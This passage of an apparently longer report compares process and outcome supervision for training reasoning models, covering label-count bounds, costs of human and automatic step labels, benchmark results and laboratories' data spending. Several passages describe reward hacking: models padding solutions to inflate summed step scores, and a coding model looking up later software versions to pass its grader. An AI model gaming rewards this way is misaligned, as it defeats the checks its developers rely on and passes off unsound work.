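Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a less favourable result for long solutions. A wrong first step makes failure more likely, but the model may repair it, and a good first step may come before a later blunder. Each further step therefore weakens the connection between the first step and the outcome. To tell from outcomes alone whether a step was good or bad, a developer needs at least

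**n ≥ (1 − ε)² ÷ (η^d × Δ²)**

outcome labels. Here d is the number of steps that follow, η is the share of the difference that survives each step, Δ² is the size of the initial difference, and ε is the total error rate the developer will accept. With Δ² and ε both at 0.1, judging the first step takes the following number of labels.

| Share surviving each step (η) | Ten-step solution | Fifty-step solution |
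|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 | 1,400 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 315 million |

This is consistent with the theorem of Jia and colleagues because, as Emadi explains, coverage in this setting worsens exponentially with length, which puts it outside their guarantee. Sampling many continuations from the same starting point helps little, because their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations provide about as much information as five independent ones.

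People wouldn't necessarily have to check every step. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage manufacturing process with η = 0.85, 10,000 outcomes are enough to judge stages up to 47 steps from the end, and adding one inspection halfway through makes it possible to judge the rest. This would save less work in mathematics, because someone who checks whether a proof is still sound at step 25 has to read the first 25 steps. Replacing 50 labels with one might only halve the reading.

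Emadi's bound assumes that outcomes are the only evidence about whether a step is good. A language model has usually learned some arithmetic before it is trained on any labels, which may be why DeepMind's outcome reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal account of this effect for verifiers that write out their reasoning before predicting an outcome. The reasoning must contain information about the steps if the outcome is hard to guess from the input alone, the verifier predicts it accurately, and it depends closely on whether the steps are correct. The last condition is weaker when faulty steps sometimes lead to a correct answer by luck.

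*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a much smaller gap. For solutions with n steps, outcome supervision needs about n ÷ ln n times as many labelled examples as process supervision, or 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The measured ratio on MATH was 4.8 after adjusting for label noise. The derived ratio depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy, and the paper recommends treating the two kinds of supervision as equally efficient when a developer can't verify that condition.

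In reinforcement learning, a model also learns nothing from outcomes until it succeeds at least once. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a ten-step solution about once in nine attempts and a 50-step solution about once in 70,000. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task that took more than 12 million samples to produce one success, and instead rewards the model for reaching useful intermediate points. *h1* (2025) avoids step rewards by training on short problems before longer ones. In a simplified theoretical setting, the amount of training needed then no longer grows exponentially with problem length, and the method is equivalent to training at full length with a reward for every step. A developer may therefore be able to replace step labels with outcome labels on easier problems.

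### Step scores from a model trained on outcomes

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain step scores from a reward model trained only on final-answer labels. They take two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference and train the other. The reward for a whole solution y is

**r(y) = β × log[π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)]**

where π(y) is the probability that the trained copy assigns to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability from the reference, and β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05. Training raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others.

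A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the log of that probability is a sum over tokens. A step's score comes from the part of the sum that covers its tokens. If the trained copy gives a step one tenth of the reference's probability, the step scores 0.05 × ln 0.1, or about −0.12. If the trained copy gives it twice the reference's probability, the step scores 0.05 × ln 2, or about +0.03.

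The method assumes only that the reward has this form. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after any step then equals an exponentially weighted average of the rewards for all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. This identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's scores for whole solutions, but not that those scores are correct. Each step score estimates how much the step changes the chance of success, a quantity called the advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are valid step rewards because maximising them leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. Using the expected outcome after each step instead can lead to a worse policy.

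The training data had eight program-checked solutions for each of about 33,000 problems, or 264,000 in total. Yuan and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems from three different language models. Their best version averaged 50.4% accuracy. Their own implementation of Math-Shepherd, which trains on rollout labels, averaged 47.8% on the same problems and solutions. Math-Shepherd also needed 38.8 times as much computing for data collection and training as another of their versions, which averaged 48.4%. The choice of training objective matters, since a further version averaged 45.7%, below Math-Shepherd.

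Some of the saving disappears when the reward model is used, because scoring requires both copies. Running both raised the total computing time for best-of-N by 10% to 50%, although the researchers could sometimes drop the reference copy with little or no loss of accuracy.

When Yuan and colleagues added Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second stage of training, average accuracy hardly changed. They caution that this doesn't make step labels useless, since these labels were noisy and a better training method might have used them more effectively. The labels were also generated automatically, and the test counted only final answers, so careful human labels might still have improved the reasoning. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a later method called PRIME keeps updating this kind of reward model during reinforcement learning, using outcome labels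 on the latest solutions from the model being trained.

### Getting by with fewer human step labels

Other researchers have kept human step labels but used far fewer of them. *Process Reward Models That Think* describes ThinkPRM, a reward model trained on 8,000 step labels. Its developers had an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of PRM800K solutions, then fine-tuned models on 1,000 critiques whose verdict on every step matched the human labels. They used the human labels only to filter the critiques.

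The researchers also trained a conventional PRM from the same base model on 712,000 PRM800K labels. ThinkPRM beat it by 8% on a set of graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on a programming benchmark, although ThinkPRM had trained only on mathematics. At the earlier estimate of $1.93 to $3.86 per solution, grading 1,000 solutions would cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000, compared with at least $196,000 for all of PRM800K. The actual grading cost for ThinkPRM would be somewhat higher, because the developers also needed labels to reject incorrect critiques.

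ThinkPRM's 14-billion-parameter version started from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained largely with outcome rewards. That starting model had therefore already learned, indirectly from a great many outcome labels, much of what would otherwise require step labels. ThinkPRM also takes more compute to run than a conventional PRM, because it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check one solution.

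*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saves labels by choosing which solutions to grade. Its process reward model makes several predictions for each step, using separate output layers on one shared model. A solution is graded only if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the predictions disagree or their average is not confident. From a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched the ProcessBench score of full labelling (0.673) with half the labels, and reached 0.680 with 62.5% of them. The researchers chose the confidence thresholds using results on the same benchmark, so the saving may be slightly smaller elsewhere.

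The labels came from QwQ-32B rather than people. If the result held for human graders, the method would halve the wages paid to label a dataset like PRM800K. But people may take longer to grade solutions that are hard for a PRM to score, and may agree less often about them. Unlike OpenAI's selection of convincing wrong answers, the method needs no answer key, so a developer could use it for proofs.

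### Why there is no single exchange rate

When nearly every solution fails, marking another one "wrong" adds little information, so step labels have a larger advantage over outcome labels. That advantage shrinks as the model improves, so the number of outcome labels that can replace a step label may change between the start and end of training.

The effect of solution length is even less certain. The table shows how much the number of outcome labels needed to match step labels rises under each account when solutions grow from 20 steps to 100.

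| Account | Increase from 20 to 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Information count, 5% success | 1.5 times |
| *The Deterministic Horizon* | 3.3 times |
| Jia and colleagues, upper limit with coverage unchanged | 125 times |
| Emadi, judging the first step with η = 0.9 | About 4,600 times |

These accounts measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. The information count measures how much information a label contains, Jia and colleagues estimate the reward of a new model, and Emadi's bound applies to judging one early step. A developer would need to know which task resembles their own, and how quickly mistakes fade in their model's solutions, before using any of these figures to set a budget.

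When flawed solutions reach the right answer by luck, no number of final-answer labels may be enough to replace a step label, because the same kinds of flawed solution keep passing the check. Human graders who judge the whole solution avoid this problem if they catch the errors.

If only the final answer matters, enough program-checked labels could in principle replace step labels entirely. If the reasoning has to be correct, they can do so only where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, as on DeepMind's grade-school problems. For proofs, the alternative to step grading is a human verdict on the whole proof, so a much lower ratio of outcome labels to step labels can make step grading the cheaper choice. If the ratio of 4.8 measured on MATH also held for proofs, step grading would cost less unless it took more than 4.8 times as long as a verdict.

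## What automatic step labels cost and how good they are

Automatically labelling the steps of a short competition solution costs at most a few cents in computing, compared with an estimated $1.93 to $3.86 in wages for a human grader. Automatic labels can be used to train useful process reward models (PRMs), and with careful filtering they have produced better PRMs than OpenAI's human labels did. But on olympiad-level proofs, most automatic graders miss errors that people catch.

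### The price of rollout labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) established the method that later work on rollout labels followed. They had a language model finish each solution eight times from every step, and counted a step as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer.

Suppose a solution has ten steps of about 50 tokens each. Completions from later steps are shorter, so assume an average of 250 tokens. With eight completions per step, labelling the solution takes 10 × 8 × 250, or 20,000 tokens, which costs 2 cents at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Prices vary with the model and the supplier, but they would have to reach about $97 per million tokens before the completions cost as much as the lower human estimate.

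*SPARE* reports that rollout labelling on MATH problems used an average of 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds per solution. The experiments ran on eight A100 graphics processors. If each processor cost $2 an hour and all eight worked on one solution at a time, labelling a solution would cost 18 cents, which is still less than a tenth of the human price. Inefficient use of hardware can therefore affect the cost more than the number of tokens does.

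Wang, Li and colleagues automatically labelled about 440,000 solutions. At 20,000 tokens per solution, the computing would cost $8,800, while human grading at the PRM800K rate would cost between $849,000 and $1.7 million. They describe the computing cost as a limitation of their method but say it is still far lower than the cost of human labelling. They don't give a price for either.

The saving from automatic labels shrinks as solutions get longer, because the cost of generating completions grows with the square of the solution's length, while the time a person needs to read it grows roughly in proportion to length. Compared with a 10-step solution, one with 100 steps of the same length needs ten times as many sets of completions, and each completion is about ten times as long. The total rises to 2 million tokens, or $2, which is within the range of the human estimate for PRM800K.

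### Labels without repeated completions

A model can also read a solution once and label each step. In the *SPARE* method, the model is given a reference solution. It matches each step to the relevant steps of the reference, explains its assessment and labels the step. This took 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds per solution, or about half a cent at the same assumed price. On a small set of hand-labelled MATH solutions, 76.2% of its labels were right, compared with 76.4% for rollouts. On grade-school problems, the figures were 87.5% and 87.3%. SPARE was therefore cheaper than rollouts and about as accurate, but it needs a worked solution as well as an answer.

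Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, score a step without generating completions. They compare the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers with and without the step. Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of each of four plausible wrong answers from 0.10 to 0.05. The rise adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score, and the four drops together add another 0.69, so the step scores 1.39. A useless step leaves the probabilities unchanged and scores about zero.

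This cut labelling time by 84% and the number of generated tokens by 98% compared with eight rollouts per step. Time fell less than tokens because the model still has to read the text. A PRM trained on the new labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels for the same solutions. When Lee and colleagues left out the wrong answers and scored steps only by the right answer's probability, the resulting PRM was worse than chance at ranking correct steps above incorrect ones.

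Rollouts and this probability method both need a known answer, which a proof doesn't have. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gets step labels for proofs from Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. A model writes each step in both ordinary language and Lean's formal language, without seeing whether the formal version works. Lean then checks the steps in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model reads the error message and tries to separate mathematical mistakes from faulty Lean code.

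The project produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs with no human grading. It started from about 17,800 theorems, so it kept about 60% of the attempts. The researchers don't report the cost, but most of the proofs came from Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model. If the two model calls for each attempt used 20,000 tokens in total at $15 per million, each attempt would cost 30 cents and each proof kept about 50 cents.

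Labels from an exact checker can still be wrong, because Lean checks the formal step but the label is applied to the sentence beside it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, read 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 that Lean had passed, but found no error in 20 of the 47 that Lean had rejected. The researchers then dropped the types of failure that mostly came from the Lean code. Even among the two largest types they kept, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound.

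*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) comes closest to free labels. It took puzzles such as stacking blocks and the Tower of Hanoi, and used a planning program to find the shortest solution from each position. Simple rules then scored each possible move from 0 for an illegal move to 1 for one on a shortest path. This method labelled 984,974 steps on ordinary processors, without sampling from a language model. Adding these labels to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data improved PRMs on mathematics and, especially, on other kinds of reasoning. But a planner can score only problems with clearly defined moves and goals, so its labels can supplement those on written mathematics, not replace them.

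The table puts the estimates together. All the dollar figures for automatic labels rest on the assumed token prices.

| Source of the labels | What it needs | Estimated cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, worked example | Answer key | 2 cents |
| Rollouts, as measured for *SPARE* | Answer key | 1.1 cents |
| One reading by a model, as measured for *SPARE* | Reference solution | 0.5 cents |
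| Lee and colleagues, if cost follows time | Answer key | 0.3 cents |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Theorem stated in Lean | 50 cents |
| Human grading, PRM800K | Trained graders | $1.93 to $3.86 |

### Why rollouts pass wrong steps

A rollout label records whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is right. In the bread problem, the model wrote 120 − 55 = 65 after adding Sam's sales incorrectly. A model continuing from there might notice the mistake and add the sales again, or it might repeat the confusion that led the original solution to the right answer by luck. Either way it ends with 55, and the wrong step gets a "correct" label. Any flawed solution with a right answer has this problem, because it reached that answer from its wrong steps.

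More completions can make this worse. If a model recovers from a certain wrong step with probability p, the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

If each completion from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer, the step passes 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. Their labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more.

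A stricter rule would cause the opposite mistake, rejecting good steps. On a hard problem, a model may reach the right answer only 10% of the time even from a good step, and all eight completions will fail 43% of the time. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tried requiring more of the eight completions to succeed. The resulting PRMs got worse as the requirement rose, so the team recommends accepting a step after a single success.

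When a weaker model completes the solutions, rollouts mark more right steps as wrong, because the model fails more often, but they also catch more wrong steps, because it repairs fewer of them. This may explain why rollouts in the *SPARE* study, which used small models, caught most of the wrong steps. The single-reading judge passed most of the right steps but missed more of the wrong ones, so the researchers suggest combining the two methods.

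### Rollout, model-judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on rollout, model-judge and human labels. The rollout and model-judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The human labels came from PRM800K, which they count as 264,000 samples, presumably because OpenAI's graders rated alternative versions of some steps.

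They tested each PRM on best-of-8, where only the final answer counted, and on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a PRM that marks every solution as sound scores zero.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
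| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human graders, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The human labels gave by far the best score for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. They also did better on hard problems. On olympiad-level Omni-MATH solutions, the PRM trained on human labels scored 44.3, compared with 36.1 for the one trained on the model judge's labels and 19.8 for the one trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems. On grade-school problems, the rollout labels did better than the human ones, 74.0 to 68.2.

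Best-of-8 ranked the PRMs in nearly the reverse order, but the differences were small and none of them beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2. A rollout-trained PRM learns to predict whether a solution will end with the right answer, and best-of-8 checks only that answer, so it gives full credit to solutions that reach it through wrong steps. When Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on such solutions, the one trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. A developer who wants low trace error would get very little from the cheaper labels.

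This also helps explain a result that seems contradictory. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their automatic labels was better at choosing among MATH solutions than one trained on PRM800K. Their test scored only final answers. Their dataset was also four times as large, and its solutions resembled the ones the PRM had to choose between, while PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

The comparison between human and automatic labels is imperfect because the Qwen team's human labels covered different solutions from the automatic ones. Only the rollout and model-judge labels covered the same solutions, and the judge's labels led to a ProcessBench score 6.4 points higher. A better judge would probably have widened the gap, since the one used, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored only 61.2 when tested directly on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9.

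Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping only the roughly 40% of solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. At 2 cents per solution for the rollouts and half a cent for the judge, each solution kept would cost about 6 cents. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on labels filtered this way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points more than the one trained on PRM800K. It also found 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers.

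So automatic labels can beat an existing set of human labels, but the developer needs many more of them. In a larger experiment, the team labelled 3 million solutions with rollouts and kept 1.5 million after filtering. At the same prices, labelling them both ways would cost about $75,000, compared with at least $196,000 for the human grading of PRM800K. That is still a large saving, but much smaller than the hundredfold difference in price per solution.

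### Olympiad-level proofs

The advantage of the filtered labels doesn't carry over to the hardest mathematics. Pandit and colleagues used ProcessBench's scoring method to measure first-error detection on Hard2Verify, their olympiad-level benchmark. The Qwen team's best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
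|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the Qwen team's judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |

The weaker models failed mainly by accepting almost every step. For example, the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generalised from a single input without justification. Hard2Verify's graders counted unjustified steps as wrong, which ProcessBench's graders did only when the gap affected the solution, so some of the drop between the two benchmarks reflects a stricter standard.

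GPT-5 did much better, and its score rose to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked it to label every step and then took the first one it marked wrong. Longer reasoning also helped. The open model gpt-oss-120B went from 61.5 to 74.6 on labelling individual steps when switched from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made little difference. A developer with a fixed computing budget should therefore spend it on longer reasoning before adding more quick readings.

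Even a careful reading by a model costs far less than a person's. The benchmark capped each model's output at 32,000 tokens, and an output that long would cost 64 cents at $20 per million tokens. Human grading and review of the same solution would cost an estimated $128 to $255, at least 200 times as much. However, a developer who chose the model would have to accept a substantial number of wrong labels.

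Newer models have been tested on an easier version of the task, in which they judge only whether the whole solution is sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 86.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 83.1% and Claude Opus 5 81.0%. These scores aren't comparable with the 69.7 for finding the first error. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on whole solutions in the original study, with a different prompt and a different reasoning limit, so the later scores don't show clear progress.

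The Lean labels helped a much smaller model approach those results. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same way, one on their Lean labels and one on PRM800K's human labels. The copy trained on Lean labels scored 72.8% on Hard2Verify's whole solutions, compared with 63.1% for the other. On ProcessBench, the copy trained on human labels did better, scoring 83.0 to the other's 74.9. The researchers suspect that differences in grading rules explain most of that reversal. They didn't train a copy on the same proofs with a model judge's labels, so the gain on Hard2Verify may come partly from training on proofs instead of short solutions with numerical answers.

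### What people still check

As models took over the labelling, people began checking samples of the models' labels instead. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a PRM for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The open model QwQ-32B labelled 109,664 steps in 31,728 attempts. The researchers graded 50 of the attempts themselves and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels in those attempts.

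Fifty attempts contain roughly 175 steps, so the 84% agreement rate has a sampling error of about three percentage points, or more if mistakes cluster in certain attempts. QwQ-32B marked 64% of all steps as good. If the researchers did the same, they would have agreed with it about 54% of the time by chance, which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.65. That is respectable, but the sample is too small to show much about rarer kinds of step.

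Kim and colleagues ran a larger check with another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which relabelled 500 steps under the same rules and agreed with QwQ-32B on 81% of them. Agreement was 91% for final answers and 77% for searches, but only 56% for steps of pure reasoning, which made up 0.5% of the training data. Nearly every step in mathematics is reasoning, so the 84% is weak evidence of how well people would agree with a model's labels on a proof.

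An audit costs far less than labelling everything. At the PRM800K rate, grading 50 solutions would cost $97 to $193. A margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points, at 95% confidence, would require grading about 1,300 steps, or 370 solutions as short as these, for $700 to $1,400. At the Hard2Verify rate, however, even 50 solutions would cost $6,400 to $12,750. That gives developers a reason to audit hard proofs with a model, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did, although it may miss the same errors as the model it checks.

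Human labels on hard problems are easier to afford in a benchmark because many developers can use them. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models against 1,860 step labels, and later researchers have tested new models against those labels without paying for more grading.

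## What developers say and what they pay for

Developers who publish their methods have mostly moved from human step labels to answers that a program can check. They mention the cost of human labels, but they worry at least as much about models learning to exploit the reward model. Laboratories still pay experts and, by rough estimates, spend more than $10 billion a year on training data.

It is less clear how the closed laboratories train their models. Pandit and colleagues call those laboratories' methods a secret, and attribute recent progress in open models to training on checkable answers. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, say that OpenAI's o1 model also learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Neither account rules out the use of step rewards at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.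 Some people still earn money by checking reasoning, since Mercor advertised in late 2025 for mathematicians to find weaknesses in a model's steps. It is unclear from the posting whether their judgements would train a reward model or only test a finished one.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write solutions like the ones that scored well. One of the best-documented large examples is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the model wrote 16 solutions to each question. For mathematics, a program gave a solution 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if not, with a separate reward for following the required layout. For programming problems, tests replaced the reference answer.

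The training method then compared each solution with the others in its group of 16:

**A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation**

where r is the solution's reward and A is how strongly training pushes the model towards that solution, or away from it if A is negative. If four of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, leaving aside the layout reward. Every token in a solution gets the same value, including the wrong addition in Sam's bread solution.

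R1-Zero learned without labels on individual reasoning steps. It trained for 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This kind of training makes an answer key much more valuable because the model keeps changing. Human step labels apply to solutions the model may no longer produce, but developers can use the same reference answers to grade its new attempts, even when those contain mistakes not found in any earlier dataset.

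An answer key helps train a model only if the problem is neither too easy nor too hard for it. If all 16 solutions in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing. A group will contain both right and wrong solutions 28% of the time if the model solves the problem in 2% of attempts, and 15% of the time if it solves it in 99%. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested that a laboratory might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Laboratories therefore need a supply of new, harder problems, even though checking the answers costs almost nothing.

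Checking final answers also limits which problems a developer can use. DeepSeek's mathematics data contained 26,000 questions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because it was difficult to determine whether they were correct.

### DeepSeek's objections to process reward models

In 2023, Lightman worried mainly about the cost of human data and the shortage of expert graders. Lightman also thought that researchers had concentrated on outcome reward models because the answers that came with MATH made those models easy to train. Eighteen months later, *DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models (PRMs) among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gave a wider set of objections.

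One objection is that reasoning doesn't always divide neatly into steps. OpenAI trained its generator to put each step on a new line, but R1-Zero learned to stop partway through a solution, write "wait" and go back over its work. A grader would have to decide whether a wrong line still counts as an error if the model corrects it 20 lines later.

The researchers also found it hard to judge whether a step was correct. They say automatic labels may not be good enough and manual annotation "is not conducive to scaling up". The remark about manual annotation is the only part of their case that directly concerns the cost of human labels.

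The remaining objection from DeepSeek's researchers is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task properly. They consider it inevitable with a model-based PRM. Suppose training adds up the PRM's step scores. Ten sound steps at 0.95 each earn 9.5, and the model can double this by adding ten more that restate what it has already shown. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI did, removes that incentive, but a model can then gain by packing doubtful reasoning into fewer steps. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

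They still found PRMs good at choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search, which is consistent with OpenAI's results. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefit was small compared with the extra computing. They don't give scores for the runs that used PRMs, and caution that their failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

Much of this argument also applies to outcome reward models. DeepSeek's researchers used neither kind for reasoning tasks, because both are learned and a model can exploit them. They did use learned reward models for qualities that a program can't check, such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

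### Free labels did not make step rewards standard

The price of human labels does not appear to be the only reason step rewards haven't become standard in large training runs. OpenAI released its human labels, PRM800K, for free in 2023, and Lightman said the aim was to let other researchers explore PRMs without the expense of collecting such data. By the end of that year, automatic labels cost a few cents per solution. DeepSeek's researchers knew of both options, since they cite OpenAI's study and Math-Shepherd, but they still decided against PRMs.

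This is strong evidence that the price of existing labels was not the main obstacle, but weaker evidence about the price of suitable ones. PRM800K contains solutions that GPT-4 wrote in short, separate steps, while the mathematics examples that DeepSeek later used for supervised training averaged about 6,100 tokens. A PRM trained on the short solutions might judge the long ones badly, and a developer who wanted human labels for long solutions would have to pay for new ones.

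According to Pandit and colleagues, step rewards had brought only limited improvement over outcome rewards in reinforcement learning because process reward models measured whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step itself was correct. This weakness applies more to cheap automatic rollout labels than to the human labels in PRM800K, so the disappointing results don't show how well careful human labels would have worked.

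Step rewards have beaten outcome rewards in some recent experiments, for example by about ten points in the grade-school comparison in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) reports a much larger gain from steps that a program checks. The method leaves the language model unchanged and builds a separate program around it from ten basic operations. Some of these are ordinary code, and others include small language models trained for one job. Each operation's output must pass a check. For example, a request to use a software tool must name an existing tool and supply the right kinds of input. When the final output is wrong, the method works backwards to find which operations could have produced what was needed.

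At a matched budget, models of about 30 billion parameters using this method beat models trained with reinforcement learning by an average of 27.8 points on a programming benchmark and a test of tool use in conversations. The comparison changes the whole system as well as the feedback, so the gain can't all be attributed to step checks. But when Bhat replaced the guided search with random choices from the same set of permitted programs, the median score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%, so using the errors to guide the search evidently mattered a great deal.

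The method works only where a program can check the intermediate results, which rules out most proofs written in ordinary language. Like DeepSeek, Bhat also objects to PRMs, calling them learned judges that a model can game. The result therefore supports step-level feedback but not paying for human labels.

### Laboratories are buying more expert time

Laboratories do not seem to be making a general effort to save money on experts, since their payments to companies such as Mercor have risen. Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2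 billion in four months.

If one supplier's contractors received the 60% to 70% share that Sacra estimates, they earned between $335 million and $391 million from foundation-model companies in six months. At $90 an hour, that would buy about 4 million hours of work, roughly 500 times the estimated hours needed to grade all of PRM800K.

Estimates for the whole industry are rougher. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article on the data business, cites investors and insiders who estimate that the laboratories spend over $10 billion a year on training data, with about five companies accounting for nearly all of it. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that this data probably costs more than the computing used for training.

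Barber and Denain reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated environments, and compare it with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. But environments are only one kind of human-made data, and research computing includes experiments as well as final training runs. On either account, laboratories could easily afford another dataset like PRM800K.

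Some of the money still pays for grading. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers. In *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also increased their use of *reinforcement learning environments*, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which a model can practise. Each task comes with an automatic grader, which may be a program that tests the result or a language model that applies a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

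The table compares the prices that Barber and Denain collected with the earlier estimates for step grading.

| Purchase | Approximate price | What it can grade or support |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels, competition problem | $1.93 to $3.86 | One solution |
| Step labels, olympiad problem | $128 to $255 | One solution |
| Task with an automatic grader | $200 to $2,000 | Any number of attempts |
| Copy of a website | $20,000 | Many tasks, sometimes hundreds |
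| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Many tasks, sometimes hundreds |

Automatic graders also need human work, because models exploit their flaws. One coding model could look up later versions of the software it was supposed to repair and find the solution there. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they test a grader many times against such exploits, and that quality control limits how fast they can produce tasks. Checking results with a program therefore reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, so reward hacking alone doesn't explain why laboratories prefer automatic graders to PRMs.

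One interviewee thought that demand for mathematics "might be shrinking", and another said that mathematics tasks were easy to make but improved other abilities less. Office work is one of the main areas of growth. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, says that the company has raised $750 million and will use part of it to build environments for complex work. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Foody has an interest in predicting strong demand for experts, but the purchase suggests that Mercor expects its customers to want more than grading.

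Palazzolo adds that experts find it increasingly hard to devise questions that the best models can't answer. This would reduce the return on human grading of ordinary competition problems even if wages stayed the same.

### Human graders returned for proofs

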